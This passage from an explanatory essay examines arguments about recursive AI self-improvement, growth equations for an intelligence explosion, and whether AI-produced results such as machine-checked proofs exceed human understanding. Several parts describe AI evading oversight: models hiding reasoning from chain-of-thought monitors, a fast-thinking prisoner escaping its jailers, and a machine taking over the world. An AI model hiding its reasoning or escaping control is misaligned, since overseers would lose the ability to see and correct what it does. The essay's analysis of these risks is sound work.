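| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, 10% divided by the generation number | 1.3 | 1.6 | No limit, but 100 takes about 60 billion billion generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, each gain half the last | 1.2 | 1.2 | Never above about 1.2 |

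The steady gain compounds to 1.1 to the power of 50, or about 117. The halving gains multiply as 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on, and the product levels off at about 1.21. The 95 per cent row is a more serious problem for the view that self-improvement leads to an explosion. For ten generations it looks a lot like steady growth, and someone with a rough measure of intelligence might not notice the difference, but it levels off at about seven. Early gains therefore can't establish that gains will last.

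None of this gives a date, because the table counts generations, not years. If each generation takes a week, the steady gain passes 100 in less than a year. If each generation also waits three months for human review, the same growth takes more than 12 years. Proportionality could therefore hold in a human-machine team without producing growth that its members would call an explosion.

Chalmers thought that gains were more likely to grow than to shrink. As evidence, he compared Alan Turing with an average person. He thought the difference in their design ability was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single data point from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's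 contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so the example does not tie design ability to intelligence. Both criticisms seem right, and they leave the proportionality thesis with very little direct evidence in Chalmers's paper.

In 2012, in a second paper called *The Singularity*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries and was mildly disappointed that none of them had focused on the thesis. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had come closest, objecting that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions require every gain to be at least δ. That is true, but it leaves open whether machines can keep making gains of that size.

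Chalmers also relayed a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a "superteacher" surpasses every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Chalmers objected that nobody may be able to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, since the human brain can only take in so much. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone can't show that an intelligence explosion is likely.

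A human-machine team partly shares the teachers' difficulty, because proportionality has to hold for the whole team and its people, unlike its machines, can't outgrow the limits of the brain. Chalmers's argument covers some such teams. He counted people as artificial if they had brain implants or tools so well integrated that they extend the mind, so these people can qualify as AI+. But he suspected that enhancing a biological brain would be "at best a first stage", since the brain would still hold the system back.

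### Effort, resistance and reinvestment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the argument into a question about rates in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His formula is

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this weighted effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

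If effort and recalcitrance both stay constant, intelligence rises in a straight line. Once the machine does the design work, effort rises with its intelligence, so constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, though perhaps at a modest rate. Bostrom got faster growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so that doubling a machine's intelligence halves the difficulty of each further gain. Thorstad reports that intelligence in this model doubles in 7.5 months and approaches infinity at 18 months, a type of curve discussed in a later section. Bostrom thought the rise from human level to superintelligence would very likely take years at most, and possibly only minutes. *Superintelligence 6*, a commentary on the relevant chapter, explains that he uses "slow takeoff" for a rise that lasts decades or centuries.

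Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance came from the history of computing. He asked readers to suppose that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he thought was about what Moore's law and better software had achieved. Thorstad objects that the research effort behind Moore's law was not constant. Researchers became about 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and the industry had to increase its effort to compensate. Thorstad also argues that doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't double a machine's intelligence. On these figures recalcitrance has been rising, and Bostrom's formula then predicts slower than exponential growth.

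The formula is the same whether people or machines supply the effort, so it can describe a team. If human effort adds to machine effort, a fixed staff matters less as the machines improve, and the team eventually improves about as fast as machines alone would. But the machines' effort may be useless without some human contribution, such as a decision about what to try next, in which case total effort can't grow much faster than the supply of those decisions. Bostrom's ratio doesn't show which case is closer to the truth.

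Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, had asked much the same question in terms of return on investment. If a system uses its thinking to make larger, faster or better-designed minds, how much more thinking does it gain in return? He illustrated this with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. Whether such a reaction grows depends on k, the average number of neutrons in the next round for each neutron in this one. It keeps growing if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1.

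Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. The level rose that slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons arrived late, from fission products that took time to break down. Without the late neutrons, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

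Yudkowsky used the pile only to label three possibilities, and said he was not arguing by analogy. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which vastly more computing produces only slightly better thinking and AI never pays for itself as a replacement for skilled people. If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion", in which AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy. An "intelligence explosion" requires a prompt k well above 1. The machine then reinvests its gains at once, by rewriting its software or acquiring more computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

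Late neutrons are also a good model for the people in a human-machine team, though Yudkowsky did not use them that way. If a team's k is above 1 only because of what its people add, the loop grows at roughly human speed, and removing the people to speed it up would stop the growth. If the machines' own k is above 1, the people make little difference to the speed. Measuring the whole team's progress isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, just as Fermi's total of 1.0006 isn't enough to work out what the prompt neutrons would do alone.

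Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, largely because of human evolution. Natural selection didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains apparently did not become drastically harder to make. Natural selection is also slow and blind, whereas a system that improves itself gets better at improving. He concluded that a self-improving machine will either stall or explode, and that steady progress is possible only in a narrow range between the two.

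This evidence is indirect, because the time evolution took to produce a better brain may be a poor guide to the compute developers need to produce a better network. The claim that machines either stall or break through also applies only to machines that get no outside help. People can help a stalled machine past each obstacle, and we would then expect steady progress.

### One machine or a whole economy

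The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky, who then shared a blog, began a long public debate on these questions in late 2008. Hanson recalled in *When Is "Soon"?* that both expected machine intelligence to arrive and to matter a great deal. They disagreed over what Yudkowsky called "foom", in which, for example, one harmless-looking machine in a basement becomes powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world.

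Yudkowsky summarised Hanson's opposing view but warned that Hanson hadn't confirmed the summary. In this view, no single AI is likely to matter much beside an economy of more than seven billion people. For some time, most of an AI's progress will come from research done elsewhere in that economy rather than its own work on itself. Growth speeds up gradually as AI does more of the world's thinking. Hanson still predicted a world economy that doubles every month to every year, compared with about every 15 years at present.

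Hanson's model relied on copying human-level minds. Yudkowsky replied that better minds would count for far more than additional ones, because no number of chimpanzees can do the intellectual work of one human. Hanson answered that leaving an effect out of a formal model did not mean he thought it negligible.

The other reply concerned how improvements spread. Knowledge crosses borders. China could grow at about 8 per cent a year while Australia grew at 3 per cent because China was importing what other countries had already worked out. Genes don't spread between species in this way. The ancestors of humans kept moving further ahead of chimpanzees because none of their genetic improvements reached the chimpanzee gene pool. Whether one AI system can move far ahead of the others therefore depends on whether its improvements spread to them, as technology does between countries, or remain its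 own, as genes do within a species.

Hanson's objection counts against the common picture of Good's conclusion, in which one machine leaves everybody else behind. It doesn't count against the proportionality thesis, because gains can compound across an economy as well as inside a machine, and in his own forecast they do. It also doesn't count against the human-machine version, since an economy in which AI gradually takes over more of the research is a human-machine team, at least at first.

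Chan and colleagues (2026) consider self-improvement within a company, which is larger than a basement project but smaller than the world economy. The company has thousands of staff and enough compute for a far larger artificial workforce. Its AI systems find better software, and the improved systems rejoin its research almost immediately, whereas new chips would take years. Hanson's objection applies to the extent that rival firms can learn or copy what the company discovers.

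### Intelligence that depends on its surroundings

In his essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, François Chollet, the inventor of the neural network software Keras, rejected the idea of a mind that improves by itself. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argued that a brain is one part of a larger system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He said that the environment is currently the bottleneck, and that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in civilisation. He also argued from evidence, in a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, that none of the billions of human brains that have existed has designed an intelligence greater than itself.

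The empirical argument proves less than it seems to, because no single brain has designed and built an airliner from nothing either, yet large organisations routinely produce them. But the argument does weaken line 3 of Good's argument, for the reason given earlier. If it is civilisation that designs things, a machine has to match a large part of civilisation, or join it, before it can do better.

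The claim about the environment is more serious because it challenges the proportionality thesis. If the environment limits a mind, a mind that is 10 per cent better in the same environment will be less than 10 per cent better at designing minds. Chalmers had already answered commentators who feared that AI would lack a body or a culture. He wrote that developers can supply both by giving the AI a robot body and placing it among other intelligent systems. His answer provides the AI with an environment but does not address whether that environment would limit it.

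Human history supports both sides. Humans get far more out of the same planet than chimpanzees do, so a better mind can evidently loosen the limits its environment sets. But Yudkowsky himself points out that all recorded technological progress took place with essentially the same human brain. Most of that progress must have come from accumulated knowledge, tools and institutions, as Chollet says.

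The external resource that matters most in AI research is computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues consider the evidence mixed on whether limited compute would prevent runaway growth. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause runaway growth. If researchers can keep learning from small experiments, limited compute may not stop them. There isn't enough data yet to tell which is the case.

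Chollet's view describes the human-machine version well. If most intelligence lies in tools and institutions, the way to increase it is to improve those, as Engelbart proposed. But a shortage of compute slows human-machine teams as well as machines working alone, because both have to run their experiments on the same computers.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad grants that machines may come close to human intelligence, but he considers runaway growth from there so implausible at the outset that its defenders need unusually strong evidence. His main reason is that discoveries get harder to make once the easy ones are gone, as fish get harder to catch in a pond that nobody restocks. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries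 raised their spending on agricultural research by more than 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems rather than the researchers, so machines will face it too.

He adds that one slow component can hold up everything else, the same limit that would have kept Licklider's gain below sevenfold. He also cites research finding that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

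The point about linear gains is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale. In chess's Elo ratings, a fixed gap always means the same odds of winning, so a linear rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chalmers warned in 2010 that an explosion on one scale of intelligence can be a gradual rise on another. Computing power is also only one source of progress. By Yudkowsky's figures, the chess program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue while using roughly a fifth of the computing power, because programmers had found better algorithms.

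The fishing argument is stronger, but a loop can continue even as ideas get harder to find if research effort grows fast enough to compensate. Both sides cite Moore's law, which gives a sense of how fast that might be. Thorstad takes the 18-fold fall in researchers' productivity from 1971 to 2014 as evidence of falling returns. Over the same period, a doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip about 3 million times. If the chips had been doing the research, that improvement would have had to produce only an 18-fold increase in useful research to keep chips improving at the same pace. Any larger increase would have sped up the improvement.

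Thorstad replies that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. The best chips of 2022 had 33 million times as many transistors as those of 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. The dispute therefore returns to the proportionality thesis, now as the more practical question of how much additional research a better machine does. Chan and colleagues express the balance as a number, the returns to research effort, which must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate after full automation. The central estimates they cite exceed 1, but with wide uncertainty, which a later section examines.

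Thorstad's objection applies to the human-machine version at least as strongly as to the machine-only one. A team faces the same falling returns, and its human members can't copy themselves to compensate. However, the human-machine version is a weaker claim, and Thorstad allows that falling returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. A team that worked several times faster for a decade and then slowed down would achieve everything Licklider hoped for, though far less than Good predicted.

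## The argument that the results would exceed human understanding

How fast a technology improves does not determine how well people understand it. Computer chips improved rapidly for decades, and engineers could still explain how each transistor worked. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s and still lack a full account of why they work. So people might understand AI that improves explosively, or fail to understand AI whose gains soon level off.

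Writers who expect the results of recursive self-improvement to exceed human understanding usually argue that changes may arrive faster than anyone can review them, that a design may work without anybody knowing why, or that a machine may be too clever for people to anticipate. These problems need different remedies. A long pause would let people catch up if the only problem were speed. It would help with opaque designs only if researchers used the time to find explanations, and it wouldn't make people as capable as the machine.

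### Speed

In 1993, Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind much like a person's that runs much faster. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers, and argued that they couldn't hold the prisoner for long. At that ratio, the prisoner does a year's thinking in about 32 seconds of the jailers' time. The jailers might still understand everything in the prisoner's notes from that year, but they would need about a year to work through them.

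Society may also absorb new ideas too slowly for faster invention to have its full effect. In a 1998 debate about Vinge's ideas on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits with technology, Hal Finney suggested that ideas might leave laboratories far faster than society could take them in. He feared a "social shear" between people who pushed ahead and people who hung back. Robin Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than people could implement, and that the rate at which people absorbed changes had long limited economic growth.

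Hanson's brake is weaker inside an AI company, where the user of a better training method may be another AI system that can adopt it at once. Chan and colleagues calculate that within about a year and a half of full automation, research might make a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks, if the returns to research effort stayed at their central estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. If a government then held a one-year inquiry into AI, the systems it examined would be out of date by the equivalent of ten years of progress at today's pace when it reported.

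Whether that speed does harm depends on how fast people can respond. In cybersecurity, AI can speed up both attack and defence. It could also speed up the design of viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to one patient at a time. Doctors might fully understand a new virus and still be unable to vaccinate people in time.

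### Opacity

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers can find small mechanisms inside a trained system, much as neuroscientists do in brains, but they can't fully describe its overall behaviour. Pachocki calls large training runs experiments that sometimes surprise the people who run them, and says the results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

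People wrote the training algorithm and understand it, but they still can't explain the neural networks it produces, so this kind of opacity doesn't require runaway self-improvement or a superhuman machine. Damien Sullivan, another contributor to the Extropians email list, thought people had been living with such things for years. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or the spreadsheet program Excel. But some engineer can explain each part of a 747, so the manufacturer as a whole understands its aircraft in a way that no company understands its neural networks.

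As a partial substitute for understanding a model, developers can read its written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, for signs of bad intentions. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers often have to supervise those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down. He hopes to repair the method, but expects a lack of confidence in monitoring to limit AI progress more and more. If he is right, the difficulty of understanding models will slow recursive self-improvement for as long as developers insist on knowing what they have built.

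Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We Must Not Be Frightened by Silicon Valley's 'AI Braking' Argument", 2026) objects that AI can be controllable even if nobody can explain it. People choose the training data, the optimisation method and the measure of error that training reduces, and they can stop the training. The commentary accuses Pachocki of treating something not yet known as unknowable in principle. But his essay says only that researchers have no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. The results of training also still surprise people, so choosing what goes into it doesn't amount to controlling what it produces.

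The commentary is more persuasive about Pachocki's remedy. He wants to build an automated AI researcher to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards. People wouldn't fully understand that researcher either. Huxiu concedes that scientists have used instruments before they understood them. But early telescope users could look at a distant building and then walk over to check what they had seen. An automated alignment researcher would be useful in the same way only where people could test its answers independently.

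### Predicting a stronger player

Vinge's event horizon rests on the argument from superior ability. Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the strong form of this argument, that the future after smarter-than-human minds is "absolutely unpredictable", just as Deep Blue's moves are to a weaker player.

The comparison is roughly right about chess moves. Suppose an amateur can guess half of a grandmaster's moves. The chance of guessing all 40 in a game is then one in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. But the amateur can easily predict who will win. In chess's Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

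1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 800 points, the expected score is 0.99.

The amateur can predict the result because the grandmaster wants to win and is good at finding moves that lead to a win. Many different games end that way, and the amateur doesn't need to know which one will occur. The result is easier to predict when the grandmaster is stronger, even though the individual moves are harder to predict. The prediction depends on knowing the grandmaster's goal. If the grandmaster is secretly trying to lose to a child, an onlooker who relies on the ratings will confidently predict the wrong result.

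Limits on what is possible also make outcomes easier to predict, whatever the player's goals. Even the cleverest player can't beat a careful opponent at noughts and crosses. Superhuman machines would likewise be limited by the laws of physics and a finite supply of energy.

Finney made a similar argument using insects. Butterflies know nothing about human society, but they can often get by treating people as large animals to avoid. In the same way, he argued, people might predict some of what superhuman minds do without understanding their thoughts. That is true but not very reassuring, because butterflies have no concept of insecticide, and the human behaviour they fail to predict may include what kills them.

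Vinge's claim was more modest than "absolutely unpredictable". In the 1998 debate he reduced it to two statements: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said he liked to speculate about what would follow, though he usually admitted first that he had no business doing so. Hanson had hoped for something more specific to argue about, and complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes.

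The event horizon argument still supports a limit on how well people can predict a smarter machine's methods and inventions. People can predict some outcomes, though, if they know what the machine is trying to achieve. That condition is hard to meet with AI because, as Pachocki writes, systems can fail to carry the values from their training over to unfamiliar situations. An AI far cleverer than people but with a known goal could therefore have more predictable results than a less capable AI with unknown goals.

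People who fail to predict a chess move may still understand it afterwards. A commentator can explain a brilliant sacrifice to amateurs who would never have found it. Vinge thought that people couldn't understand some minds even with such explanations, and called those minds strongly superhuman. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog time, would ever arrive at a human insight. Nobody knows whether a mind could surpass ours by a comparable gap. Unlike dogs, people have language, which lets them divide a long argument into short steps, write them down and check them one at a time. Mathematical proofs consist of such steps, so they are a good place to look for results that machines can reach and people can't follow.

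### Proofs that people can check but not follow

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by AI, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 45 per cent came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean's checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person can therefore learn that a theorem is true without following the proof.

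The person still has to understand what the theorem states. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a guide from a project for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how Fermat's Last Theorem can be misstated. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b, c and n when n is 3 or more. An obvious two-line version in Lean is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

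An expert can spot that mistake at a glance, but other statements are much longer. Mathematicians have carefully checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, but it doesn't yet cover everything. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs more than 10,000 lines of extra code. The company Axiom used AI to verify the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem means, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because an error in the list would have made the theorem false.

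OpenAI's release had a simpler gap. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, and Xena saw no reason to expect its remaining tests to fail. A sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three papers that had no Lean code. Machine checking reduces how much people need to read, but they still have to understand the question and make sure that the code answers it.

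Many mathematicians want a proof to do more than show that a theorem is true. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a line from the geometer Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding." Before the October release, OpenAI had found solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, that become infinite in finite time. According to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), the Lean proof leaves little doubt that the result is correct, but the version in ordinary language is "mostly incomprehensible". The paper also calls most of the explanations in the October release impenetrable.

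The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, went further in this direction. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November as millions of lines of Lean code with no accompanying paper. Two organisations behind Lean and Mathlib confirmed the proof the next day. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first said a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, then admitted that he had been joking and that it came to 60,000. Reading 60,000 pages at ten pages a day would take more than 16 years.

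De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that such code isn't a proof, because a proof has to be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. That is partly a dispute about a word. If the code is correct, the Riemann hypothesis is true whatever one calls the code. But insight also affects what people can do next. In a project on packing spheres in higher dimensions, a company used AI to complete the formal proofs before the mathematicians could. The mathematicians found the company's code so troublesome to clean up that they threw it away and did the work again, still with plenty of help from AI.

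None of this shows that the proofs are beyond human understanding. Alpöge made his longer than necessary for fun and added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Landymore was writing eight days after the release, which is very little time to digest any major proof. Avigad and colleagues also name two AI results that added to human understanding, OpenAI's work on the unit distance conjecture in geometry and Anthropic's on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Other mathematicians have since built on both. AI can evidently produce deep results that people can understand, so much of the difficulty with the others may come from poor writing and length.

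The argument from speed applies even when specialists could understand every proof, because papers can arrive faster than people can read them. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising, generalising and using it, and that a flood of manuscripts uses up the attention this requires. In a 1979 paper with Alan Perlis, they had already argued that proof is a social process. If a specialist needed a month for each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, reading them all would take 60 years. Three hundred specialists could finish in under three months, but they would never catch up if a similar batch arrived every month.

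Explanations may also become easier to produce. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, points out that proofs and computer programs are closely related, and hopes that research on how people understand programs will also apply to proofs. In the 1980s he recorded what programmers said aloud as they worked on software, and explored how a computer might understand programs for them. An AI that could condense a 60,000-page proof into a short list of ideas would make the proof easier to understand, even for readers who were no more intelligent than before.

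### Would amplified people understand?

Some people favor intelligence amplification as a way to avoid the event horizon altogether. Vinge wrote in 2010 that many enthusiasts thought it "a safe and comforting path". People who became smarter along with their technology might find the singularity as "transparent and navigable" as earlier technological revolutions. He still worried about human aggression if extreme amplification came abruptly, but he thought amplification could also come gradually.

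His doubt concerns how amplified people would behave. Whether they would understand what was happening is a separate question that depends on what the amplification improves. A tool that supplies finished answers can help people achieve more without helping them understand more. In 1993, Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get top marks in any written intelligence test, and he counted such teams as a form of amplification. Alpöge and Claude are a much stronger team of the same kind. They proved what was perhaps the most famous open conjecture in mathematics, but Alpöge then said he couldn't produce anything readable.

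People who already understand a piece of work can also use tools to look for mistakes in it. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) describes how he uses AI and Lean to verify his own papers.

Changing the brain itself could do more, since a person with a better memory might hold a much longer proof in mind. But Vinge asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had grown great enough could have with "the soul that it was originally". If only the later self understands the new world, the person who chose to be amplified has to trust that self much as everyone else does. Gradual amplification would make each step easier to foresee, though it might be too slow to keep up with machines.

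### While people remain in the loop

Speed alone can't take a human-machine team's work beyond human understanding if every change waits for a proper review, because the team can then go no faster than its reviewers. Code review has already become a limit at Anthropic. But a company in a hurry might let reviewers approve changes they haven't read, or stop asking for reviews. The argument from speed would then apply to the team, even if people were still officially part of it.

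Human-machine teams already train neural networks that people can't fully explain, though people do understand the training methods. AI systems that do research could make this opacity worse by inventing training methods that people don't understand either.

An AI's superior ability matters less as long as people can recognise its mistakes. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. More than half of the tasks that its AI agents completed successfully in four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Even if the agents no longer need such help, people can still judge any work that has a clear test. But nobody knows how to write "this model will behave well in situations no one has tried" as a formal statement that the proof checker Lean could verify.

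People also need to stay good enough at the work to judge it. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less AI research, they may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find problems. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026) explains that when a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three other models to find what is wrong with it and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors aren't independent. A reviewer who had lost the expertise to read the argument critically would have only that agreement to rely on.

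## Growth equations: when acceleration becomes a mathematical singularity

An endless series of improvements can fit into a few years if each takes half as long as the one before. Suppose computers double in speed after two years and also do the research behind the next doubling. They now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and so on. These infinitely many intervals add up to four years, at which point computer speed would be infinite.

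Ord gives this as a simple version of a model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research. The original equations, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), also include people:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines that can do a person's work. It starts at 1, when there are only people. x is the computing power that a dollar buys, and R is yearly spending on artificial researchers. The first equation describes how fast that spending enlarges the community. In the second, the percentage growth rate of x rises with c, so a larger community makes computing get cheaper faster. Solomonoff set the constant a so that people alone would double x every four years, which was roughly the pace at the time.

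If R is 1, then at starting prices a year's spending buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has. The community then becomes infinite in under five years. With a tenth of the money it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth a little over 21. Any budget above zero eventually gives the same result, because people keep making computing cheaper until even a small budget buys many machines.

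Solomonoff didn't expect the community to become infinite. He wrote that infinities in science usually show the equations are breaking down, and he identified the weak point in his own equations as the assumption that computing keeps getting cheaper. Price reductions had so far required a series of radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. But he thought research capacity could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. He compared the effect to a single year that brought relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and digital computers.

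### Faster than exponential

Modellers often describe self-improvement with one equation:

dA/dt = kAʳ

A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant. The exponent r determines how much a more capable system speeds up further progress. Economists derive r from how quickly ideas get harder to find and how well researchers work in parallel.

If r is 0, progress runs at a constant speed however capable the AI becomes. If r is 1, doubling the capability doubles the speed, which gives exponential growth. In general, each doubling takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. For r = ½, each takes about 1.4 times as long, so growth keeps falling further behind an exponential. For r = 2, each takes half as long, as in the four-year example. For any given r above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a fixed fraction, so the total time for all the doublings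 is finite.

The table starts each case at a level of 1, growing at 10 per cent a year.

| Speed of progress in proportion to | Level after 10 years | After 20 years | After 50 years | When it becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A constant (r = 0) | 2 | 3 | 6 | Never |
| √A (r = ½) | 2.3 | 4 | 12 | Never |
| A (r = 1) | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 | Never |
| A¹·¹ (r = 1.1) | 2.9 | 9.3 | 1,024 | Year 100 |
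| A(1 + ln A) | 5.6 | 595 | About 10⁶⁴ | Never |
| A² (r = 2) | Infinite | | | Year 10 |

In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec explored the boundary between the finite and infinite cases. As r approaches 1, the singularity moves further into the future but "never actually goes away". With A(1 + ln A), which rises only slightly faster than A, there is no singularity. Squaring the logarithmic factor brings it back. Multiplying by the logarithm of the logarithm instead gives faster growth than A(1 + ln A), still without a singularity, and the pattern continues with further nested logarithms. The threshold for a singularity therefore lies just above the product A × log A × log log A and so on.

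If dA/dt = kA ln A, growth accelerates but never reaches a singularity. The logarithm of A doubles at regular intervals, so A itself squares at regular intervals, for example from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Because these intervals never get shorter, A cannot reach infinity in a finite time. Ord's general test is to add up the time a system needs for each small rise in A, which is the size of the rise divided by the speed of progress. Growth has a singularity only if the total, from the starting level up to infinity, is finite.

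In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec that Ord cites, Kurzweil argued that kA log A, which does not produce a singularity, was more plausible than a power above 1, because it is hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". One way to get this equation is to let A be the number of AI researchers and suppose that each one's output rises in proportion to log A because they learn from one another. Ord finds this plausible but fragile, since growth could easily drop out of this narrow range if ideas became harder to find.

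The choice between the two types of curve matters less for forecasting than the argument implies. In the table, the curve with no singularity reaches 10⁶⁴ after 50 years, when the curve with r = 1.1 has just passed 1,000. The second curve catches up only in the last tiny fraction of a second before year 100. A forecast of how capable AI will be in 20 years depends on the speed of growth over those 20 years, which has very little to do with whether the curve eventually becomes infinite.

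### People and computers in the same equation

Moravec had earlier compared people, computers and a combination of the two. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed of its computers. Each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, so V = eᵂ. People working alone add to knowledge at a steady rate:

dW/dt = 1

Computer speed then grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed:

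dW/dt = V

This has a singularity. Moravec thought the most realistic case was the sum of the two, in which people keep working at the same pace while computers gradually overtake them:

dW/dt = 1 + V

This model also has a singularity, and people's help makes it arrive sooner. Suppose that people alone would double computer speed every two years, and that computers start out doing one-hundredth as much research as people. Computers alone would need about 289 years to reach the singularity, but with people's help they would need only about 13. If computers start out doing as much research as people, they would need about 2.9 years alone and 2 years with help. In this model, people's help makes a huge difference at first but matters very little by the time the singularity is near.

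That result depends on the plus sign. If every advance also needed some human work, a fixed number of people would limit knowledge to a steady rate of growth, and computer speed would grow only exponentially.

Moravec considered V = eᵂ too optimistic because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He repeatedly weakened the assumption and was surprised by how long the equations kept producing a singularity. They still produced one when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, which could happen if both the speed of each computer and the number of computers rose in proportion to knowledge. When total computing power grew only in proportion to knowledge, the equations no longer produced a singularity.

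### Why real loops need shorter and shorter rounds

All these equations assume that improvements feed back instantly. In practice, a system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can help. Audio feedback also involves a delay, because the sound has to travel from the loudspeaker back to the microphone. At a distance of 30 metres, this takes about a tenth of a second, so a smooth curve describes the rising howl well enough. A round of AI development can take months or years, so a smooth curve may describe it less well.

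Ord replaces the smooth curve with steps. If each round adds an amount f(A) to capability, then

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

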